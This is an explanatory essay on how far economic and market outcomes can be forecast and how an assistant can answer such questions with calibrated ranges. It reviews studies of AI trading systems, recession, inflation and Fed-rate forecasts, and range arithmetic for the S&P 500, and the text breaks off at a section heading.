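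Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know an outcome. Search tools can also leak answers by returning pages written after the event. The review raises the same concern about *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which reported parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. That result came from questions that had already resolved, and the system's live test covered only 64 markets.

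A better remedy is to train models only on text from before the period they are tested on. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained twelve small models, each on text available up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. They had the models classify 61,290 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares, then simulated buying on good news and betting against the shares on bad news. When each model judged only headlines from after its cutoff, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio (average return above the safe rate, divided by volatility) of 3.20. When the 2024 model judged all the headlines, the ratio was 3.65. Look-ahead bias therefore inflated the result but did not account for most of it. However, the strategy trades every day, so it could lose much of its return to trading costs.

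Statistical corrections for luck do not catch this bias. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) deliberately gave a strategy access to future prices. It had an implausibly high Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed two standard tests for results that come from trying too many strategies. Those tests are designed to detect lucky results, but this strategy's returns came from using future prices.

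### Profits on live markets

The most striking live profit comes from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. South Park Commons, an investor in the forecasting company Preseen, writes that Preseen's founder turned $35 into roughly $1.9 million there in seven months. Kalshi's prices are fairly accurate on the whole. Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* reports a study by Kalshi's own researchers in which the prices had a Brier score of about 0.09 three months before a market closed. The founder's system presumably made its money on the contracts that were mispriced.

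Luck could produce a fortune like this if enough people tried. Someone without an edge has at most a 1-in-54,000 chance of multiplying a stake 54,000 times, since fair bets don't change average wealth. If a million people each gambled $35 as recklessly as possible, up to 18 of them could end up with $1.9 million, and others would hear about those winners. But Preseen's results in contests that Metaculus scores are also evidence of skill. South Park Commons reports that one of Preseen's bots came first out of 164 in a fall 2025 bot tournament, and that Preseen came third out of 1,283 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. Preseen also beat all the humans in Market Pulse, a finance tournament, in the second quarter of 2026. A human led the next round, according to FutureSearch's standings.

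Astral Codex Ten asked the founder whether he could multiply his money by as much again, which would have made him richer than almost anyone alive. He said he couldn't, because his AI had already taken the limited easy money on Kalshi and people with similar systems had started to compete for the rest. On such exchanges, a few thousand dollars of trading is enough to correct the price of many contracts. The edge may have been real, but it would not support a large investment fund, and it is weak evidence that AI can predict the stock market's direction.

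*Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* reports that on August 5, 2025, FutureSearch's AI system forecast the finances of every company in the S&P 500. FutureSearch then set up a portfolio of hypothetical trades. It bought the shares that looked most undervalued and sold short those that looked most overvalued, so it would gain if their prices fell. By May 2026, the portfolio had beaten the S&P 500, with an alpha of 21% a year and a Sharpe ratio of 3.1. Over nine months, that ratio gives a t-statistic of about 3.1 × √0.75, or 2.7.

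A portfolio with no edge would do that well about once in 270 tries, but the result is weaker evidence if many firms were trying. If 200 firms without an edge each ran one such portfolio, there would be about an even chance that at least one matched FutureSearch's result, and firms with poor results have little reason to publish them. All the trades also came from one set of forecasts, so a single theme, such as a good year for one type of company, could have driven many of their results. FutureSearch designed its method to forecast companies' long-term cash flows, and nine months is too short to test those forecasts well. FutureSearch no longer actively updates the tool.

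In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) ran a larger experiment. Each trading night from April 2025 to January 2026, they had a leading American AI model search the web and rate every company in the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies. They calculated the return from buying the 20 top-rated shares at the next morning's opening and holding them for a day. This portfolio gained about 50%, while the index gained about 26%. After adjusting for the market, company size and other common sources of return, they report an alpha of 0.184% a day, with a t-statistic of 2.46. The draft's tables show 0.334% and 2.96 for what appears to be the same portfolio, so the exact figures need some caution.

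The model may have shown skill, but only at the top of its ranking. When Chen and Pu divided the companies into 50 groups by rating, the alpha fell to almost zero by the fifth or sixth group, and the lowest-rated shares did not do reliably worse than expected. Across all companies, the ratings had almost no correlation with the next day's return. A user who asks about a particular share is therefore unlikely to benefit, since on most days it will not be in the top 20.

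The portfolio also replaced 57% of its companies on an average day. Chen and Pu estimate that trading costs would take less than a tenth of the alpha, because these shares are cheap to trade, but a private investor might pay more. The daily horizon they emphasize had the best results of the four they tested. The weekly and monthly versions also had significant alphas, so the choice of horizon doesn't explain the whole result. But all four versions cover the same few months, when the market was rising strongly.

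### What ordinary chatbots have achieved

In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a study at Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested a method closer to ordinary use than running a thousand searches a night. At the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked four chatbots to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index. They then simulated buying shares in the five companies with the highest scores and selling short the five with the lowest.

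When the researchers asked the chatbots a simple question, the resulting portfolios beat the index by an average of 0.35% a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Detailed instructions about what to calculate raised this to 2.24%, although only two of the four chatbots had significant results. When the researchers also checked the chatbots' work and had them correct it, the figure rose to 3.04%. One chatbot, for example, had used the accounts of Amadeus Fire instead of those of Amadeus IT Group, an unrelated company. Such mistakes were easy to miss because the chatbots' explanations read well.

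Ten months is a very short record for comparing the simple and detailed questions. Corrections could also continue after the first day of the month, so the researchers may have seen some of the price movements the chatbots were supposed to predict, even though their queries used only earlier information. The result for simple questions does not have this problem, and it is the most relevant to someone who asks a chatbot what to buy.

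*AI managed household portfolios* describes a similar test of American shares. From August 2025, researchers asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for portfolios that would beat a market index over a year, and recorded the results as they happened. After six months, the portfolios were 1.7 percentage points ahead of the S&P 500. When the researchers compared each share with others of similar size, valuation and recent performance, the lead shrank to 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

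The chatbots had mostly chosen large technology companies that were often in the news, and these shares were riskier than average. When the chatbots were given no special instructions, their portfolios tended to move 1.6% for every 1% move in the market. If the market returned 5 percentage points more than a safe asset, a portfolio like that should return about 8 points more than the safe asset without any skill. Beating the index by 1.7 points in a rising market is therefore unimpressive. Newer models may do better, but showing that would require a separate live test.

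### Hedge funds that adopted AI

Hedge funds, which invest for institutions and wealthy people, seem to have gained more. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) inferred funds' use of AI from their trades. They had ChatGPT analyze companies' conference calls with investors and measured how much its answers helped explain each fund's trades, beyond what ordinary financial data explained. By this measure, the share of hedge funds using generative AI rose from 21% in 2022 to almost 60% in 2024.

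Funds at the 75th percentile of reliance on AI had risk-adjusted returns that were, on average, 2 to 4 percentage points a year higher than those of funds at the 25th percentile. Because this is an average over many funds, it is less likely than the Kalshi or FutureSearch results to reflect the selection of a lucky winner. The greater worry is that funds that adopted AI may also have been improving in other ways. Sheng and colleagues compared results before and after ChatGPT's release, which accounts for lasting differences between funds but not for differences that appeared around the time of the release.

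The gains went to larger, older and more active hedge funds, and those that had already hired AI specialists gained much more. Other investment companies had the same access to ChatGPT but did not benefit significantly from using it. This suggests that ChatGPT was useful when combined with expertise and data that most of its users lack.

### What a general assistant can say about itself

Specialized systems do far more work than a chatbot does for a quick reply. When Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system one question, it took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. Analyzing the S&P 500 once cost FutureSearch at least $10,000. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that prize-winning bots in a fall 2025 survey called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the others. It estimates that good tools and procedures improve forecasts about as much as nine months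 of progress in the underlying model. The record of such a system therefore doesn't show how accurate a chat reply written in seconds will be, even if both use the same model.

An assistant can say that some specialized AI systems may beat some market prices, but that it has no live record of doing so. Saying "no one can predict this" would be too strong, since some systems may be able to, and saying "my analysis suggests a fall" would imply a forecasting ability the assistant hasn't demonstrated. If it can search the web, it will usually help more by finding the market's own forecast than by adding one. A live record of beating market prices would change this, but only if it came from the same version of the assistant using the same tools.

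Even if a popular assistant had a real edge, it would be hard to share with users, because prices would soon reflect an answer that millions of people received. Sheng and colleagues found that share prices came to reflect information more efficiently as hedge funds adopted AI, which leaves less mispricing for the next user to exploit.

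## Sorting a prediction by how far it can be forecast

An assistant with no edge over market prices can still answer many economic questions well. On December 4, 2026, for example, traders saw about a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, would raise interest rates the following week. "Nobody knows" would have been a poor reply to a user who asked about that decision, though it is a fair reply to one who asks where the dollar will be in March. An assistant should therefore first decide what kind of claim the user has made.

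The table starts with the claims that are hardest to forecast and ends with ones that need only arithmetic. The order is rough, and the time horizon can matter as much as the subject.

| Claim | What forecasters can do | Public number to quote |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of a share, currency or coin over weeks or months | Very little beyond the current price | Today's price, or the futures price |
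| When a recession will start | Give rough odds, and often recognize a recession only once it has begun | Average probability in a survey of economists |
| Share returns over the next ten years, given today's valuation | Lean above or below average, with large errors | Share prices relative to ten years of average earnings |
| House prices in a city next year | Expect part of last year's change to continue | Last year's change in a local price index, minus inflation |
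| Unemployment and inflation next quarter | Beat simple rules by a useful margin | Median forecast in a survey of economists |
| The next central-bank decision | Usually name the outcome in the last days before it | Probability implied by interest-rate futures |
| Size of market swings over the next month | Tell calm periods from turbulent ones | Volatility implied by option prices, such as the VIX index |
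| Effect of fees and compound interest | Calculate it | The rate in the contract |

### Prices over weeks and months

Currencies are about as hard to forecast as shares. In 1983 the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested the leading exchange-rate models at horizons of up to a year. They gave the models the actual later values of inputs such as interest rates, which no forecaster would have had, but the models still did no better than assuming that the exchange rate would stay the same. Cryptocurrencies have a shorter history, and most have no earnings to compare with their price, so forecasters have even less information to use.

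Users sometimes support a market forecast with a forecast of company profits. According to MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026), analysts expect profits per share to be $427.70 in 2027, about 17% more than in 2026. Over the past 25 years, such estimates were 5.9% too high on average, and lowering this one by that much would reduce the expected growth to about 10%. But analysts overestimated profits in only 16 of the 25 years, so the correction could easily be wrong for 2027. The bias is public, so knowing about it is unlikely to give anyone an advantage in the market.

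### Recessions

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, checked forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, and found 153 of them. In April of the year before, the average private forecast predicted only 5 of the 153, along with 8 recessions that didn't happen. By October of the recession year, forecasters had recognized 118. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were about as poor.

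Economists may fail to predict recessions because they lack information, or because they fear that a false alarm would hurt their reputations. An and colleagues found that forecasters also underestimated booms, and took this as some evidence that forecasters lack information.

The study tests only each economist's single best guess of growth, which is harsh in one respect. An economist who thought a recession had a 30% chance would normally still predict growth, and would be counted as having missed the recession if one came. The study therefore shows that economists were almost never confident of a recession a year ahead, but it doesn't show whether they gave sensible odds.

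Recent survey odds of a recession have, if anything, been too high. Economists surveyed by Bankrate (2025) gave the United States a 39% chance of entering a recession by September 2026. The average estimate had earlier reached 65% while the Fed was raising rates to fight inflation, according to My Valley Jobs Today's *From AI bubble fears to the job market's 'Great Freeze'*, but no recession followed. Two misses are weak evidence of this, though, since an event with a 39% chance should fail to happen 61% of the time.

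The Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists, asks for the chance that US output will shrink in each coming quarter. The answers in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) suggest how quickly knowledge runs out:

| Quarter | Chance of a fall, previous survey | Chance of a fall, new survey |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 25.1% | 13.3% |
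| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 24.5% | 20.0% |
| First quarter of 2027 | 25.7% | 21.5% |
| Second quarter of 2027 | 23.0% | 22.0% |

Three months of news nearly halved the odds for the current quarter but hardly changed them for the most distant one. In the November 2025 survey, reproduced in EconomicGreenfield's *Philadelphia Fed* (2025), the odds for every quarter covered were between 22.9% and 26.3%. Economists seem to give much the same figure for any quarter about a year away, as they would if they knew little about it beyond the base rate.

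In the latest surveys, economists showed little concern about an imminent downturn. *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (Chinn, 2026) reports that they expected continued growth and a low chance of a decline. *FT-Booth Survey* (Econbrowser, 2026) reports that when the Financial Times and Chicago's Booth School asked economists when the next recession would start, the most common answer was 2029 or later. Those economists thought the most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending.

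A user may instead cite the yield curve, which compares interest rates on short-term and long-term government debt. Short-term rates are usually lower, and the curve is "inverted" when they rise above long-term rates. The Cleveland Fed's *Yield Curve and Predicted GDP Growth* notes that inversions came before each of the last eight American recessions. It also lists three notable false alarms, in 1966, in 1998 (when the curve was only very flat) and from late 2022 to late 2024. This record is better than the economists', but the rule points to a recession "in about a year", which is too vague to support a claim about next spring. One of the eight successes was the 2020 recession, which began with a pandemic that bond traders could not have foreseen in 2019. Econbrowser's *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?* shows that the rule is less reliable abroad, where some recessions began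 without an inversion.

Recognizing a recession that has already begun is easier than forecasting one. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025) describes an algorithm that would have detected all six American recessions since 1978, with one false alarm in 2023–2024. The algorithm gives a recession probability of 0% for January to August 2026. An assistant should report this as "no alarm", because a method that has produced a false alarm isn't reliable enough to support a probability of exactly zero.

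### Long-run returns and house prices

Expensive share markets have tended to earn less over the following years. A common measure of how expensive they are is the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE), which divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years. In *Price-Earnings Ratios as Forecasters of Returns* (1996), Robert Shiller used a similar ratio to project the S&P 500 over the next decade. The historical pattern implied that the index would lose more than a third of its value after inflation, but ten years later it had gained more than half. An assistant can say that a high CAPE is a reason to expect lower returns, but the error in any one decade can be very large.

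House prices have more momentum than share prices. In *The Efficiency of the Market for Single-Family Homes* (1989), Karl Case and Robert Shiller studied homes that sold more than once between 1970 and 1986 in four American cities. When a city's inflation-adjusted prices rose or fell one year, they tended to move the same way the next year, by a quarter to a half as much. Errors in a price index can create false momentum, so Case and Shiller split the homes at random into two groups and used one group's past prices to predict the other's later prices.

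If a city's prices rose 8% more than inflation last year, this pattern suggests a further rise of 2% to 4% after inflation. In the share market, traders would buy at once and remove the pattern. Houses are expensive to buy and sell, and nobody can easily bet against an overpriced one, so the pattern can persist without giving anyone an edge after costs. It is also little help in predicting the price of a particular house. Case and Shiller could explain no more than 4% of the variation in individual homes' yearly price changes. Momentum is least useful at a turning point, when a long rise gives way to a fall.

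### Unemployment and inflation

Economists can forecast unemployment and inflation a few months ahead because these figures change slowly. *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Stark, 2010) compares the survey's forecasts with a "no-change" rule, which assumes that the latest figure will continue. The table gives the survey's root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared miss) divided by the rule's, so 0.70 means the survey's error was 30% smaller. The data cover 1985 to 2007, or 1993 to 2007 for the bond rate.

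| Quarters ahead | Unemployment | Inflation | Ten-year government bond rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current quarter) | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.02 |

Economists kept an advantage in forecasting unemployment for a full year, although part of it came from seeing the current quarter's first monthly figure. Their typical error grew from 0.25 percentage points one quarter ahead to 0.58 points four quarters ahead. On inflation, most of their advantage was gone after three quarters. On the ten-year bond rate, which is a market price, they had almost no advantage after two quarters.

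Chudik and Martínez García, in *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, compared 318 forecasts of inflation over the coming year, made between 1980 and 2019. Private forecasters had a mean squared error of 1.58 and the Fed's staff 1.63, so the staff's expertise and access gave them no overall advantage. A simple average of the two did slightly better, at 1.54, so an assistant should quote a survey median instead of one prominent economist. Even that average typically missed by about 1.2 percentage points. Those were mostly calm years, and errors have grown since the 2008 financial crisis, so errors today may well be larger.

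Economists' forecasts for 2026 were better for unemployment than for inflation. In November 2025 they expected unemployment to average 4.5%, and by August 2026 they expected 4.3%. They had expected consumer prices to rise 2.9% (Gascon, 2025, *Revisiting Professional Forecasters' Past Performance and the Outlook for 2026*), but by August 2026 they expected 3.6%. Growth can be even harder to forecast. The St. Louis Fed's *Professional Forecasters' Past Performance and the 2025 Economic Outlook* (2024) reports that economists predicted 1.3% growth for 2024, but by the end of that year about 2.7% looked likely.

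The monthly job count is closely related to the unemployment rate, but it is difficult to forecast even days ahead. American employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, while economists polled by Reuters had expected 65,000, according to EconoTimes' *Strong October Payrolls Lift Bets on December Fed Rate Increase* (2026). An assistant should therefore be less confident forecasting the job count than the unemployment rate.

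### The next interest-rate decision

Traders bet on the Fed's decisions through federal funds futures, contracts tied to the average overnight interest rate between banks in a given month. The price is 100 minus the average rate traders expect. The exchange operator CME turns these prices into probabilities in a free tool called FedWatch.

A simplified example shows how. Suppose the overnight rate is 3.88% before a decision on December 9, and the December contract trades at 96.00, which implies an average of 4.00%. The old rate applies for 9 of the month's 31 days and the new rate for 22, so

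4.00 = (9 × 3.88 + 22 × new rate) / 31

The expected new rate is about 4.05%, a rise of 0.17 percentage points. If the Fed will either raise the rate by 0.25 points or leave it unchanged, the implied chance of a rise is 0.17 / 0.25, or 68%.

The implied chance of a quarter-point Fed rate rise in December 2026 went from 70.7% at the end of October to 95.4% by November 18, according to EconoTimes' *CME FedWatch Puts December Quarter-Point Fed Hike Odds at 95.4%* (2026). On December 4 it was 94.6%, and traders on the prediction market Kalshi put it at 95%, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi traders price 95% chance of Fed rate rise in December* (2026).

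EconoTimes' *Markets Price 94.6% Chance of a 25-Basis-Point Fed Hike Dec. 9* (2026) reports that FedWatch assigned the other 5.4% to a half-point rise, leaving 0% for no change. An assistant shouldn't conclude that a rise is certain, because futures prices show only the average expected change, here about 0.26 points, and FedWatch divides that average between the two nearest quarter-point steps. The price would be the same if there were a small chance of no change and the chance of a half-point rise were correspondingly larger than 5.4%.

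Futures prices are less reliable over longer periods or in a panic. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, traders shifted toward expecting the Fed to stop raising rates, and Good Judgment notes that they were wrong. In November 2025, economists expected the Fed to lower its target range to 3.5–3.75% that December and cut another half point during 2026, according to CFO Dive. But EconoTimes' *Markets Price a 70.7% Chance of a December Fed Rate Increase* (2026) reports that the range was 3.75–4% by the end of October 2026 and that traders expected it to rise further.

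### The size of market swings

Forecasting how much a market will move is much easier than forecasting which way. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot observed in 1963 that large price changes tend to follow large ones, in either direction, and small changes tend to follow small ones. Robert Engle turned this clustering into a statistical model in 1982, and Tim Bollerslev extended it in 1986. In a common version, with r for today's return and σ² for the variance (the square of volatility),

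tomorrow's σ² = ω + α × r² + β × today's σ²

Suppose daily volatility is at its usual level of 1%, and ω is 0.02, α is 0.08 and β is 0.90. If the market then falls 5%, tomorrow's variance is 0.02 + 0.08 × 25 + 0.90 × 1 = 2.92, so volatility rises to about 1.7%. The extra variance then fades by about 2% a day and halves in roughly 34 trading days. A 5% rise would have the same effect because the formula squares the return, but in practice falls in share prices raise volatility more than rises do. Even a good volatility forecast is almost no help in predicting whether prices will rise or fall.

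The easiest number to quote is the VIX, an index calculated from the prices of S&P 500 options. A VIX of 20 implies a volatility of 20% a year, or about 20 / √12 = 5.8% over a month. The VIX tends to be somewhat higher than the volatility that follows, because people buy options partly as insurance against market moves, and sellers charge for taking on the risk. A user who says "the market is going to be wild this month" may therefore be making a reasonable forecast, which an assistant can check against the VIX.

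### Making a vague claim testable

"The economy will collapse" doesn't belong in any row of the table until someone says what a collapse is. A testable claim has an event, a threshold and a date:

| Vague claim | Testable version |
|---|---|
| The economy will collapse | US output, after inflation, will be at least 3% lower in the last quarter of 2027 than a year earlier |
| Inflation is out of control | US consumer prices will rise more than 6% between December 2026 and December 2027 |
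| The housing bubble is about to burst | A named national house-price index will fall at least 10% between December 2026 and December 2027 |

The threshold can change the answer. Economists put the chance of output shrinking at all in a given quarter of 2027 at a little over 20%, but a 3% fall over a whole year would be far less likely. The definition matters too, because "recession" can mean two quarters of falling output, a calendar year of falling output, or a downturn that an official committee later recognizes. The claim should also specify which official estimate counts, because governments revise their figures. Stark found that economists' typical error for current-quarter growth was 1.40 percentage points against the first estimate and 1.68 against the estimate published a quarter later.

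An assistant can answer without first asking the user to define terms. It can say, "If by collapse you mean a fall in output as large as in 2008, I think that's unlikely in the next year," and let the user correct the definition. The user may be worried about something narrower, such as losing a job, which calls for a different answer.

### Decisions that need no forecast

Many predictions inform a decision that would be the same under any plausible forecast. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the event happened. On average, it pays when the probability of the event is greater than C / L, so a forecast matters only when the plausible probabilities lie on both sides of that threshold. For example, if keeping extra savings in cash costs someone $100 a year in lost returns and would save $2,000 in expensive borrowing after a layoff, it pays at any probability above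 5%, and the person doesn't need to know whether the chance of a layoff is 10% or 30%.

Other decisions depend mostly on arithmetic. After 30 years, a fund that charges 1% of assets a year leaves an investor with 74% (0.99³⁰) of what the same investments would have produced without the fee. With a fee of 0.1%, the investor keeps 97%. These percentages are the same whether the market booms or crashes, so an assistant can state them with a confidence it couldn't justify in a market forecast.

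### Three messages

Suppose a user writes, "The dollar is about to collapse. I owe €12,000 in tuition in March. Should I buy the euros now?" The prediction is about the direction of a currency over a few months, so the assistant should say that neither it nor the user can forecast it and that today's exchange rate is about the best guess. The decision is much easier because the user owes a fixed number of euros on a known date. Buying them now removes the exchange-rate risk, at the cost of fees and perhaps a little interest, while waiting would be a bet that the dollar will hold its value or rise. If the money is already set aside, buying now is sensible even if the dollar is no more likely to fall than to rise.

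*"House prices here went up 10% last year. If I don't buy now I'll be priced out."* The user has a point, because house prices have momentum. If inflation was 3%, prices rose about 7% in real terms, and the pattern Case and Shiller found would suggest a further real rise of roughly 2% to 3.5%. If inflation stayed at 3%, a $400,000 home would cost about $20,000 to $26,000 more in a year. That gives someone who is ready to buy a modest reason not to wait, but the estimate is uncertain and the rise would probably be smaller than last year's. If buying and later selling would cost 8% of the price, or $32,000, one year's gain wouldn't cover it. How long the user expects to stay and whether they can afford the payments should matter more than next year's prices.

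*"The Fed is raising rates on Wednesday. Should I fix my mortgage before it does?"* The assistant should agree that a rise is likely and give the probability, about 95%. But lenders can see the same figure, so fixed mortgage rates probably already reflect the expected rise, and the user may gain nothing by hurrying. Whether fixed rates will be higher in a year is much harder to forecast, since they tend to follow long-term bond rates. The assistant can instead calculate what a rise would cost. On a $300,000 loan over 25 years, the monthly payment is about $1,933 at 6% and $2,120 at 7%. If the user would struggle to pay an extra $187 a month, that is a good reason to fix the rate whatever the Fed does.

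## Giving a range without false precision

Suppose a user asks in early December 2026, "Where will the S&P 500 be in a year?" Whether a share index will rise or fall over a year is close to unpredictable, but the usual size of its moves can be estimated. An assistant can therefore give a range and say how often such a range should contain the actual result.

### Working out the range

The calculation needs the index's current level, an expected growth rate and a volatility. The S&P 500 closed at 7,297 on December 4, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). This example uses a rounded level of 7,300 and assumes growth of 6% a year and volatility of 17%, both measured in log returns and without dividends.

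A log return is the natural logarithm of the final price divided by the starting price. Unlike ordinary percentage returns, log returns can be added across periods to get the total. An accountant in GOBankingRates' *The Worst Financial Advice ChatGPT Gave Me* gives the example of an investment that falls 50% one year and rises 50% the next. The average return is zero, but $10,000 has become $7,500. The log returns are −69% and +41%, and their sum, about −29%, is the log return of a 25% loss.

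If log returns follow a bell curve, 80% of outcomes lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle:

low end = 7,300 × e^(0.06 − 1.28 × 0.17) ≈ 6,200

high end = 7,300 × e^(0.06 + 1.28 × 0.17) ≈ 9,600

The index should finish below this range about one time in ten and above it about as often. The middle outcome is 7,300 × e^0.06, or about 7,750. The average is higher, at about 7,860, because the index can more than double but can't fall below zero. Of Dollars And Data's *A Century of U.S. Stock Returns* describes the same effect in American shares after inflation. Their one-year returns averaged about 9% over the past century, but their compound growth since 1871 was around 7% a year.

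The index will close lower than it started if the year's return is more than 0.35 standard deviations (0.06 / 0.17) below the middle. On a bell curve, the chance of that is 36%, or roughly one in three.

Under the same assumptions, the index has about a 30% chance of ending between 7,800 and 9,000, the lowest and highest of the strategists' targets for 2027. It has a 51% chance of ending below all of them and a 19% chance of ending above them. Ro, who compiled the targets, calls the exercise "close to pointless" because normal one-year returns vary so much. A user who has seen only the targets might reasonably but wrongly conclude that a loss is very unlikely.

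### Why expected growth is so hard to estimate

The 6% is roughly how fast the index and its predecessors grew over the past century. Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, explained why even such a long record leaves a lot of doubt. The average log return over a period depends only on the first price, the last price and the number of years between them, because the moves along the way cancel out. Someone with a price for every day therefore knows no more about average growth than someone with just the first and last prices. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically is from the truth, is

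volatility / √years = 17% / √100 = 1.7 percentage points

The true average could plausibly be between 2.6% and 9.4%. Reducing the standard error to half a percentage point would take more than 1,100 years of data from a market that didn't change in that time.

Volatility is much easier to estimate, because each day's price change is new evidence of how much prices move. Merton calculated that estimating variance from annual data gives about nineteen times the error of estimating it from daily data over the same period.

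Uncertainty about average growth hardly affects the width of a one-year range, because its standard error is only 1.7 points, while the standard deviation of yearly growth is 17 points. It matters much more for the chance of a lower close, which is 44% if true average growth is 2.6% and 29% if it is 9.4%. "Roughly one in three" is therefore a fair description of that chance, and "36.2%" would be falsely precise.

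Merton also argued that any estimate should assume a positive risk premium. Two-year US government bonds yielded 4.8% on December 4, according to Xinhua. With log growth of 2.6% and dividends of about 1%, shares would return about 5% on average, barely more than the bonds. An assistant therefore has little reason to assume growth below 2.6%, even though lower growth would be consistent with the historical data alone.

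### Checking the range against history

TopForeignStocks' *Average Annual Returns for US Stocks by Calendar Year 1926 to 2025* counts 26 losing years in the past 100, using figures from the investment firm BlackRock. That is lower than the calculated 36%, but the count appears to include dividends, which can turn a small fall in the index into a gain, as they did in 1994 and 2015. Dividends added nearly 4 percentage points a year over the century. Adding that to the 6% gives a 28% chance of a losing year, close to the historical count. Dividends are much lower now, so history is consistent with a chance of roughly one in three that the index itself will fall.

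The market rarely has an average year. In the same count, shares returned between 8% and 12% in only 6 of the 100 years, and more than 20% in 36.

The 17% figure for volatility is less secure. Merton found that volatility averaged 27.9% from 1926 to 1946 and 13.8% from 1946 to 1978. Excluding 1930 to 1934, the average for the whole period was 16.6%. So 17% is reasonable for an ordinary year, but next year may be unusually volatile.

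Changing volatility also produces fat tails, meaning extreme outcomes happen more often than a single bell curve implies. The S&P 500 fell 38% in 2008. With a constant volatility of 17%, a fall that large should happen about once in 1,500 years, but the index and its predecessors fell at least as far in 1931 and 1937.

Suppose half of all years are calm, with volatility of 10%, and half are turbulent, with volatility of 22%. Overall volatility is still about 17%, but a fall of more than 40% is six times as likely as it would be if volatility were 17% every year. A range meant to cover 98% of outcomes widens from 5,200–11,500 to 4,900–12,200, while the 80% range narrows slightly, to about 6,300–9,500, because prices vary so little in calm years. Fat tails are therefore a good reason to widen a range meant to cover nearly all outcomes. The better reason to widen an 80% range is that volatility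 over the coming year may be higher than 17%.

### Checking the range against option prices

The exchange operator Cboe calculates a one-year version of the VIX from option prices. Google Finance's *Cboe S&P 500 One-Year Volatility Index* puts it at 23.85% on June 18, 2026, with a low of 20.05% over the preceding year, so options consistently implied more movement than the 17% assumed here. Part of the difference is the premium that option sellers charge. A volatility of about 20% seems a sensible compromise.

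| Volatility | 80% range | Chance of a lower close | Chance of landing among the strategists' targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 6,200 to 9,600 | 36% | 30% |
| 20% | 6,000 to 10,000 | 38% | 26% |
| 24% | 5,700 to 10,500 | 40% | 22% |

Economists can also use option prices to calculate the probability of a particular outcome, such as a 20% rise in the S&P 500. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis publishes such figures, and Minneapolis Fed's *Current and Historical Market-Based Probabilities* explains that they also depend on how valuable money would be in each outcome. Suppose investors believe that a slump has a 10% chance, and a dollar in a slump is worth as much to them as $1.50 at other times. They will pay extra for a contract that pays out in a slump, and the probability calculated from its price will be

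(0.10 × 1.5) / (0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 14%

The extra 4 points are a risk premium. The Minneapolis Fed considers this weighting useful for policymakers, who need to know how much a loss would hurt as well as how likely it is. But a user asking about the likelihood of a fall wants the 10% figure.

Option-implied probabilities are calculated as if shares were expected to earn only the safe rate. For the S&P 500, with volatility of 24%, a safe rate of 4.8% and dividends of 1%, the option-implied chance of a lower close is about 48%, compared with 40% in the table. An assistant that quotes an option-implied probability should add that the figure probably overstates the chance of a fall.

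### Rounding and dating the figures

Before rounding, the original range was 6,234 to 9,638. If volatility were 18% instead of 17%, the low end would be about 80 points lower and the high end about 125 points higher. The last two digits are therefore meaningless, and even the hundreds are doubtful. A digit is generally worth reporting only if a reasonable change in the assumptions would leave it the same.

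An assistant should round after finishing the calculation, and should usually move the ends of a range outward, because moving them inward makes the range include fewer outcomes than intended. It could round this range to "about 6,000 to 10,000", which includes 87% of outcomes if volatility is 17% and 80% if it is 20%.

A probability near the middle of the scale can be given as a simple fraction or a multiple of 5%. Saying 33% when the true chance is 36% adds less than 0.001 to the expected Brier score. Small probabilities need more care, since rounding 2% to the nearest multiple of 5% gives 0%, which implies that the event is impossible.

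An answer should also include the date of its inputs. The S&P 500 fell by 1.5% on December 4, so a range calculated a day earlier would have been about 90 points higher at the bottom and 140 at the top. Volatility can change even faster. International Business Times' *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Just Made History* (2026) reports that the VIX fell from 40 to below 19 in six trading sessions. With the index held at 7,300, the formula would have given a range of 4,600–12,900 using the first value and 6,100–9,900 using the second. The VIX is also the wrong input here because it covers only the next month.

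Even figures about the past can go out of date. Early reports put American job growth in October 2026 at 165,000, but by December 4 the official figure was 144,000, according to Xinhua.

An assistant that can't look up the current price should give the range in percentages, here from about 20% lower to 40% higher, because percentages stay valid when the index moves. It should also say whether its figures include dividends. NYU Stern's *Annual Returns on Stock, T.Bonds and T.Bills*, a free record that goes back to 1928, includes them in its share returns, but the S&P 500's quoted level does not. Someone who applied a growth rate from that record to the quoted level would set the range too high.

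### How people read words and numbers

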